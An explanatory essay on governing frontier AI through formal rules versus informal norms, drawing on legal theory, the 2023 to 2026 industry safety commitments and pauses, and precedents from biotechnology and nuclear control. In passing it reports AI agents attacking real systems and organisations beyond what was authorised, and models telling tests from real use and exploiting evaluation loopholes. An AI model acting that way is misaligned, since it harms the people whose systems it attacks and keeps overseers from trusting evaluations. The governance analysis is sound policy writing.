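# Formal rules or informal norms for powerful AI: what rules-based governance would require

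## Rules, informal norms and dual-use technology

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governing them means deciding who may build them, who may use them, and what a developer must do before releasing one. In the United States, most of this is still informal. Companies publish safety promises and choose their own customers, and officials negotiate with them in private. This arrangement came under strain during 2026, and some companies began asking for legislation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported in late June that AI executives who had funded the push for deregulation now wanted a formal framework. A Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), cautioned that the industry prefers regulation it has designed itself.

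The practical question is who decides, and by what procedure, what people may do with a model that can find serious flaws in software or help someone with dangerous biology.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to make it generally available because of a leap in its hacking ability. Dean Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* recounts the company's claim that Mythos could knock out software that power plants, banks and armed forces depend on. Anthropic instead worked with selected firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to patch the flaws the model had found. Two months later the US Commerce Secretary restricted access to Anthropic's newest models by letter, then lifted the restriction in under three weeks. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* described a government that "seemed to make up rules on the fly".

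"Wrapping AI in rules" means replacing discretion and custom with published requirements. From here on, a rule means a published, general and enforceable requirement whose content is fixed before the conduct it governs. An informal norm is an expectation that no court or agency can enforce, maintained instead by reputation, habit or pressure. Rules and norms differ in form, and rules are not necessarily stricter, since a published rule may well allow more than a nervous official would.

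### From custom to statute

Under custom, the loosest form of control, companies and officials come to expect certain conduct although nobody has required it. The Mint article gives the example of an "emerging norm" for powerful models, an evaluation period followed by staggered release to trusted institutions. It calls this norm a good start that "needs formalising".

A voluntary commitment is firmer than an unwritten norm because the company has published it, but the company can drop it without legal penalty. The "tremendous self-regulation" that President Trump promised in September 2026, with leading AI executives beside him, is an example. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, treats it as a way of letting the companies police themselves. Governments make similar promises to one another. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* cites the BRICS countries' September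 2026 declaration, which calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy but is not binding.

Companies may ignore official guidance even though it comes from a public body. A 2023 executive order tasked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, with writing guidelines for safe and secure AI. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025 and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*).

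A case-by-case government order is binding, but only on the party that receives it. The June directive to Anthropic is the AI example. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had already restricted some of NVIDIA's chip sales to China with "is informed" letters, which notify one company that particular exports now need a licence.

Statute is the most formal of these. Under California's SB 53, for example, the biggest frontier developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state when a critical safety incident occurs.

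The measures in this range differ in generality as well as force, so they don't quite form a single scale from weak to strong. Guidance is general and public but has no force, while an order to one company has plenty of force but applies only to that company. A government can therefore become much more coercive without coming any closer to having rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call this "presidential regulation", a term they borrow from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than either statute or ordinary agency rulemaking.

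The labels can also mislead. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government review of new models before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed the restrictions on Anthropic, which had given it a preview of its model and cooperated on reducing the risks. HSF Kramer wonders how voluntary such a review can be after that. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's steps, taken together, a de facto licensing regime.

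Governance is also mostly informal outside the two countries that build most frontier models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed each provision in the legal texts of nineteen countries and the European Union. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The paper is a working draft, so the exact percentage may change, but the gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is too wide for a revision to close.

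### Fuller's eight requirements

The usual test for what would turn any of this into a rule comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In a section called "Eight Ways to Fail to Make Law", a king named Rex tries repeatedly to make law and fails each time, and Fuller draws one requirement from each failure. The requirements below are in David Luban's plain wording, which Harmon (2025) adopts in *Declaring Law*. The examples of AI failures are invented.

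| Requirement | In plain words | An AI measure that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| General | The law covers a class of people or acts | An order that names one developer |
| Public | People can read it | Test criteria that officials share only in private meetings |
| Prospective | It applies to later conduct only | A fine for a release that was lawful on the day |
| Clear | People can understand what it demands | A ban on "unsafe" models with no definition |
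| Consistent | Its demands do not contradict one another | One duty to keep all user logs and another to delete them |
| Possible to obey | People are able to comply | A duty to prove that no user could ever misuse a model |
| Stable | It does not change too fast to follow | A threshold that moves every month |
| Applied as written | Officials enforce the text they published | A "voluntary" review that officials treat as compulsory |

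The worry behind the list predates Fuller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces it to John Locke, who contrasted standing, published laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". Under such decrees, nobody could know in advance what to rely on. A developer deciding whether to spend a year training a model faces the same problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied the point to the June letter and found it troubling from a rule-of-law perspective that the public knew so few of the facts.

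Fuller's list tests only the form of a law, so a bad law can pass. A statute banning every AI model above some trivial size, for example, could meet all eight requirements and still be foolish. The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that the requirements were rules of efficiency with no moral content, since instructions for effective poisoning could also satisfy them. Fuller answered that governing people by rules they can know and follow treats them as responsible agents, and that judging them by secret or retroactive rules is an affront. Their dispute hardly matters for the design of AI law, because both men accepted that a law that fails the requirements guides conduct poorly.

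Law is supposed to be general, but every government also has to make particular decisions, such as whether to license a particular AI model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Raz's answer, that open and fairly stable general rules should guide the making of particular orders. On that reading, an official may refuse to license a single model if the official applies published criteria. Fuller himself thought that enacted general rules were unsuitable for some tasks of government, and that these might call for what he termed managerial direction. His view partly supports people who think AI changes too quickly for legislation.

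The eight requirements also leave out procedural protections. Legal theorists commonly add a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a right to answer the evidence, and a decision with reasons. A company that had lost permission to sell its main product would probably care more about these protections than about anything in the table.

### When a rule is worth writing

Law can be enforced through standards as well as rules. A legal standard is an open-ended requirement, such as "reasonable care", whose content a court or agency settles case by case afterwards. Colorado's SB 24-205, as first adopted, required AI developers and deployers to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Older law also contains such standards. Khan points out that negligence and product liability already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such lawsuits past their first stage. The companies are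 therefore subject to enforceable law, however informal the rest of their governance is.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of legal rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to investigate the problem and decide the answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to apply, because each person planning to act has to predict what the law will require, and each adjudicator then has to work it out again. A rule is therefore more economical when the same situation comes up often, since the drafting cost is spread over many uses.

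An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Suppose a legislature wants developers to test models for help with biological weapons before release. It could enact a rule: any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (the line at which SB 53 starts to count a model as a frontier model) must go through a specified test. Working out the test costs $3 million, and each developer then spends $20,000 per release on reading its computing records and filing the result. Or the legislature could require "reasonable care to identify dangerous biological abilities". That costs $200,000 to draft, but each release now takes $300,000 of legal and scientific advice about what a court might think reasonable. With N releases, the rule is cheaper when

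3,000,000 + 20,000N < 200,000 + 300,000N,

which means more than ten releases. Over forty releases the rule costs $3.8 million in total and the legal standard $12.2 million. But if models change so much that the test is useless after six releases, the rule will have cost $3.12 million against $2 million.

The case for a rule therefore depends on how many times officials can use it before it goes out of date. Rapid progress in AI reduces that number, but the effect varies by question. Hospitals, banks and security researchers may send thousands of similar requests for access to a restricted model, which favours a rule. A legal standard, or a licensing body with room for judgement, seems better for deciding whether an entirely new ability is too dangerous to release, because that question comes up rarely and looks different each time.

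Rules for AI are also harder to draft than usual because legislators would be acting before a disaster. American regulation has mostly come afterward, according to the Los Angeles Times column. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash, so its drafters had a record of what had gone wrong. Legislators writing a rule against AI-assisted biological attacks would have no such record to work from.

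Kaplow also argues that a rule tends to shape conduct better than a legal standard that gets its content later, because people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule fits its purpose less closely. The threshold of 10^26 operations covers a huge model with no dangerous skills and misses a smaller one trained specially on virology. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats this as a general weakness of rules for new technology, which often rely on a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. A one-line computing threshold is a rule, while a list of forty factors for a judge to weigh after an accident is still a legal standard.

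### Dual use

Dual-use technology has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses, often civilian and military ones. Ball asked whether models like Mythos are weapons or the next big thing in software, and replied that "the answer is both". A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help an engineer fix the flaw or a thief exploit it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* observes that when a government limits what a company may release, the burden falls on the toolmaker and not on the people who would misuse the tool. Dual-use tools also have many beneficial applications. The essay accepts that precaution may sometimes be right, but argues that it needs a stronger justification when the evidence of harm is unclear and when less restrictive remedies exist.

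Most dual-use technologies share this difficulty, but AI adds others, partly because software is easy to copy. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run or alter it, and no authority can recall the copies. The developer also can't be sure that the copies will keep their safeguards. According to Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, the administration accepted the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's guarded version of Mythos, after Anthropic had demonstrated its classifiers, filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Leicht argues that users can train such guardrails out of an open model. A rule about open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication. It also has to account for foreign developers. According to Mint, China's best models, most of them open-weight, were only months behind America's.

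One model also serves many purposes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives AI's generality as a reason to distrust the nuclear comparison, and Ball doubts that any single licensing body could handle such a range of risks. Lawmakers can try to avoid the problem by regulating harmful uses instead of the model, and most do. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The drawback, as they note, is that enforcement begins only after harm occurs. That may be tolerable for fraud but not for a pathogen, which is the best argument for rules that apply to the model itself, despite the burden on its harmless users.

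Applying such rules requires knowing what a model can do, and nobody can determine that from a list of its components. Schwab and colleagues explain that training fixes a model's abilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. Computing power gives a rough forecast of a model's general ability. Ball thought Mythos was about on trend for its size and computing power, so its general ability should have surprised few close observers. But developers learn by testing whether a given model can break into a given kind of system, and the tests carry risks too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs.

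## How informal norms have worked among AI companies

Frontier developers handle most of these dangers under voluntary commitments that they wrote themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and included these commitments despite their weak design, because in practice they govern the most capable systems. The oldest commitments date from the summer of 2023, so there is now a record to judge them by.

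### What norms do well

Companies can act on informal norms faster than legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its own agents had attacked another company, and by mid-August it had suspended part of its training. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December several AI bills, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether federal law should displace state law.

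Developers also know their models before anyone else does. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document setting out which protections a company needs in place before its models reach a given level of ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted something similar, and they describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators writing in early 2023 would have had to invent all of this, whereas later ones could copy what companies had already tried. (Gene-splicing research went the same way in the 1970s, when a pause that biologists had proposed themselves led to official guidelines in 1976.)

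A company can also fix a badly worded promise quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which the company defined in February 2026 as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" might refer to the abilities of AI systems or only to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic corrected the definition on 2 April, just over five weeks later, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). If the same ambiguity had been in a statute, developers would have had to wait for an amendment or a court case.

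Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. Voluntary measures also let a safety team aim at something other than minimising legal risk. This last advantage matters more than it may seem, because people who answer to a regulator tend to do what the regulator can check.

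All of this assumes that companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

### When informal order holds

People sometimes keep order without courts. For *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, about animals that stray onto other people's land. Legal liability depended on whether the land was "open" or "closed" range, but residents often had the law wrong and seldom used it to settle disputes. They thought owners should control their own animals. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, and let small debts even out over the years. If someone fell far behind, neighbours gossiped about them first and might later kill one of their cows.

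Ellickson hypothesized that close-knit groups develop norms that serve their members' joint welfare. He called a group close-knit if its members have some power over one another and information about who did what spreads easily among them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). At Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots and then rotated through them, so anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. The arrangements that lasted clearly defined who could take part. Users monitored the arrangements themselves or appointed monitors who answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated violations. People affected by the rules could also help change them.

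Together, the two books suggest that norms hold best among a few parties who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can penalize those who break the norms. Frontier AI companies meet some of these conditions better than others.

The number of parties is small if one counts only the leading American developers, who all met around one table in September 2026. Including Chinese developers makes it larger, and according to Mint, the best of them were only months behind. A developer outside the group can undo much of the others' restraint, because customers can go to it for abilities the others withhold.

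AI companies do deal with one another repeatedly, since they release several models a year, hire one another's staff and sell to the same customers. But many people in the industry expect the first company to build a system well beyond human ability to gain a permanent lead. A company that believes this has less reason to protect its standing with competitors it may soon surpass.

Rule-breaking is harder to see among AI companies than among Ostrom's fishers, who only had to look at who was sitting in their spot. Anybody can examine a released model, but outsiders cannot watch a training run, inspect the security around a model's parameters, or see how staff use an unreleased model. Testing only partly makes up for this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.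 A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability.

Sanctions may be the weakest part of these informal norms. A developer can criticise a competitor that breaks its word, or stop sharing information with it. Customers and employees can leave. Beyond that, the obvious way to hurt a careless competitor is to release faster, which exposes the public to two careless companies. In Shasta County, when someone killed an offender's cow, the loss fell on the offender.

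Ostrom also found that lasting groups needed outside authorities to accept their right to organise. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause in training could look like such an agreement.

Even if AI companies met every condition, their norms might not protect people outside the group. Ellickson's hypothesis concerns only the welfare of the group's members. He also wrote about nineteenth-century whalers, who settled the ownership of harpooned whales without going to court but developed no norm that limited the catch. A norm among AI companies could likewise work very well for the companies but fail the people who would suffer from an AI-assisted epidemic, most of whom are outside the group and have no say in what its members expect of one another.

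### A two-company illustration

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how much informal norms depend on companies being able to see what each other does. In every period, two companies each decide whether to test a new model properly or skip the tests. If both test, each earns 3. If only one skips, it earns 4 by releasing first and the other earns 1. If both skip, each earns 2. Both companies earn more when both test than when both skip, but in any single period each earns more by skipping, whatever the other does.

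Suppose the companies have an understanding that both will test, and that a breach, once seen, ends it for good. The other company sees a breach with probability *q*. Let *d* be the weight each company puts on the next period, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth *d* now. Skipping once gains 1 today. If the other company notices, both skip from then on, and the offender earns 2 instead of 3 in every later period. Losing 1 in every later period is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. Testing lasts only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

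*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which rearranges to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

Suppose instead that a legal penalty backs the requirement. A company gains 1 by skipping, whatever the other company does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so the penalty deters skipping if its probability times its size exceeds 1.

| Chance that a breach comes to light | Weight on the next period that the norm needs | Penalty that the law needs |
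|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.50 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | at least 0.67 | more than 2 |
| 0.25 | at least 0.80 | more than 4 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.91 | more than 10 |

Both methods get harder as breaches become less visible. A legislature can respond by raising the fine, but the most the companies can do to enforce the norm is stop cooperating. A fine also works on a company that expects its competitor to cheat, or that doesn't care about the next period.

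The weight a company puts on the next round depends partly on how likely that round is to happen. If the company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone will win the race outright first, the weight can't exceed 0.7, and the norm holds only if breaches come to light at least 43 percent of the time. A bigger payoff for skipping alone also makes the norm harder to sustain. If that payoff rises from 4 to 5, the required weight rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when every breach is visible, and from 0.80 to 0.89 when a quarter are.

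The game leaves out a lot about real companies, which differ in size and don't make a single yes-or-no decision about testing. Ending cooperation forever after one breach is also a clumsy sanction, because a mistaken accusation would destroy a good arrangement. The groups Ostrom studied did better with small penalties first. How well a fine works also depends on the agency that imposes it. Still, the game suggests that the record should show companies keeping their promises best where outsiders can see whether they have done so.

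### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and to pay outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The next administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

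Wang and colleagues assessed how fully the sixteen companies had kept their eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the White House text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

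The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Every company had reported what its models could do, which, as Wang and colleagues observe, the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights. (The study puts the average for that commitment at 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the scores it gives for individual companies can only add up to about 17.)

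Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent. The average was that high partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result in the study, on a commitment that outsiders can check.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six large developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else. This is roughly what Ellickson's hypothesis would predict for a small group whose members meet regularly. But the members are also the companies with the most frontier models and the most staff to write about them, and some commitments, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that train few models of their own.

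The scores measure only what companies disclosed about their conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero for that, even though silence about security can be sensible. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also has no baseline, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without the commitments, and the researchers themselves want future signatories to report what they changed. The study therefore can't establish that the promises failed, but it does show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider working only from what they had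 published couldn't confirm about half of what they had promised.

The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

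Because the Seoul commitments had a deadline and required a public document, anyone could see who had complied. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. In the summer of 2023, no company had one. Williams and Freund also count twelve companies in all, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had no framework about a year after the deadline, and they seem to have faced no consequences.

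Publishing a framework was also easier than following it. The promise not to develop a dangerous model constrains a company only when it has such a model, wants to release it, and can't make it safe. Each company sets its own threshold for when the promise applies, and can change it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest version of this promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, left that language out.

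Anthropic's main reason was that it could not make the world safe alone. As Williams and Freund summarise it, catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic stopped to build protections while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the position of the company in the game that tests while its competitor skips testing, except that Anthropic said it was worried about safety as well as money.

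Anthropic's second reason was about incentives. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the people who had to make that finding had a reason not to. A statute would create the same incentive if it let developers decide for themselves whether their models had crossed a legal threshold.

The old pledge always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second widened the exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This is the strategy from the two-company game, but Anthropic added that it would also press the US government to act. Many readers nevertheless thought the pledge was unconditional,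 and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

Anthropic still promised at least its existing safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It turned stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would adopt them if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. Finally, it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with better protections, provided the cost was comparable.

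Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and stopped, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they worry that other companies will also drop such pledges without publishing the new kind of reports, and that Anthropic still decides what to redact and, in most cases, judges its own performance.

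Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it also exposes a serious weakness in informal governance, because the company that had tied itself most publicly to a safety promise concluded that keeping it unilaterally would be a mistake. Williams and Freund note that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic's own reasoning supports pushing harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already said that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

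Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, ask for external review of the risk reports. These revisions show that norms can change quickly, which counts in their favour, but in this period the changes loosened the policy as well as tightening it.

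An episode from 2024 illustrates how enforcement works under such a policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also left some standard techniques out of its tests, so the results may have understated what the models could do. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations to six months. These are small lapses, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But the same company committed the breach, discovered it, decided it was harmless and rewrote the requirement.

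### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The administration called it an accord on "Super Intelligence", its preferred term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). (AP's article in December names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in place of Brockman, but the list from the time of the signing is probably right.)

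Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
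- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

The joint commitment usefully goes beyond the 2023 commitments by covering training as well as release and by involving an outside party. Covering training matters when a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

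The wording of the third layer is weaker than it first appears. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a developer with modest controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. These may come later, since the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

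Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to verify them. The accord does reasonably well on fit, since nearly all the signatories are frontier developers. It is precise about who reports to whom but vague about what counts as an adequate control. It does badly on public verification, because the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board and the four layers give neither competitors nor the public a right to see them. In the two-company game, a director may now find out about a breach, but the other company still might not.

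The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the document "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December, AP still described the accord as voluntary. It quoted Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, as saying the matter was urgent because more powerful models are harder to oversee.

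### The pauses of 2026

AI companies gave up a fair amount in 2026. This is better evidence of how informal norms have worked than the promises they signed, because promises are easy to make.

The first case was Anthropic's decision in April to hold Mythos back from general release. In July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. After Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, it stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for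 several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, halting the training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta also delayed a model. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

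These decisions took time and money, and no statute required them, so sceptics about norms have to explain why companies in fierce competition made them. The companies may have wanted to protect their reputations, which is how an informal sanction should work. They may also have feared lawsuits and regulators, in which case the law deserves some of the credit. Or they may not have wanted to sell products they couldn't control.

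But each pause followed the company's own accident or test results, and the company chose what to stop and when to start again. A pause by one developer did not oblige the others to pause. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, although it restricted access at first. If there was a norm, it was that a developer should stop after its own systems had done something alarming. Such a norm is worth having, but it applies only after the event, and the developer decides what counts as alarming.

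The pledges on evaluators look more like the beginnings of a norm in Ellickson's sense. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right", which is agreement but not a commitment.

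One company acted first and another reciprocated, as the ranchers of Shasta County might have done. The content of the pledge is also promising, because an evaluator inside a company could see breaches that nobody outside can. In the two-company game, raising the chance of discovery from a quarter to a half lowers the weight that the norm needs from 0.80 to 0.67. That benefit depends on whether the evaluators may tell anyone what they find, and on the companies continuing to let them in, which they are free to stop doing.

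Anthropic's conduct is probably the best evidence on whether written norms were what restrained AI companies. For more than two years it had a public pledge to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, though close observers doubted that it would ever act on it. It removed the pledge in February. In April it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by the end of August it had suspended some of its training. The pause was partial and for a reason the old pledge had not covered, but the company chose to pause when its policy no longer required it to.

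## How other dual-use technologies are controlled

Molecular biologists suspended some of their own research in 1974, as AI developers did in 2026, and within two years the biologists' pause had led to enforceable requirements. Controls on nuclear material, toxic chemicals, pathogens and encryption software developed in other ways. Some of these controls work only because inspectors can count something physical, while others could also apply to an AI model.

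### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and consider writing guidelines.

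Researchers appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that rose with the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The meeting ruled out a few experiments for the time being as too dangerous. NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

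Congress considered several bills on the subject over the next two years but passed none. The guidelines had force anyway, because NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered genes to try to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. NIH could also change the guidelines without waiting for Congress. It began relaxing them in 1978, once experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

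But funding conditions did not bind companies that used their own money. NIH could only ask them to comply, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city in 1977. Funding conditions would cover much less of AI development. The biologists were close-knit in Ellickson's sense, and most of them depended on the same public funder, while frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers. A government could write safety conditions into its contracts with developers, but a developer can probably give up a contract more easily than a university can give up its NIH grants.

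### Nuclear material

Nuclear technology is controlled both nationally and internationally. In the United States, anyone who runs a reactor or holds more than small amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licence holders must guard the material, keep accounts of it and admit the commission's inspectors. The commission can fine them or revoke their licences.

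International nuclear controls are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements with it by June 2025.

Nuclear material triggers control. Reactors and enrichment plants always count as facilities, and so does any other site that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a quantity in effective kilograms as its weight in kilograms for plutonium, and as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment for uranium enriched to at least 1 percent. One kilogram of plutonium therefore counts as much as 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, since 400 × 0.05² = 1.

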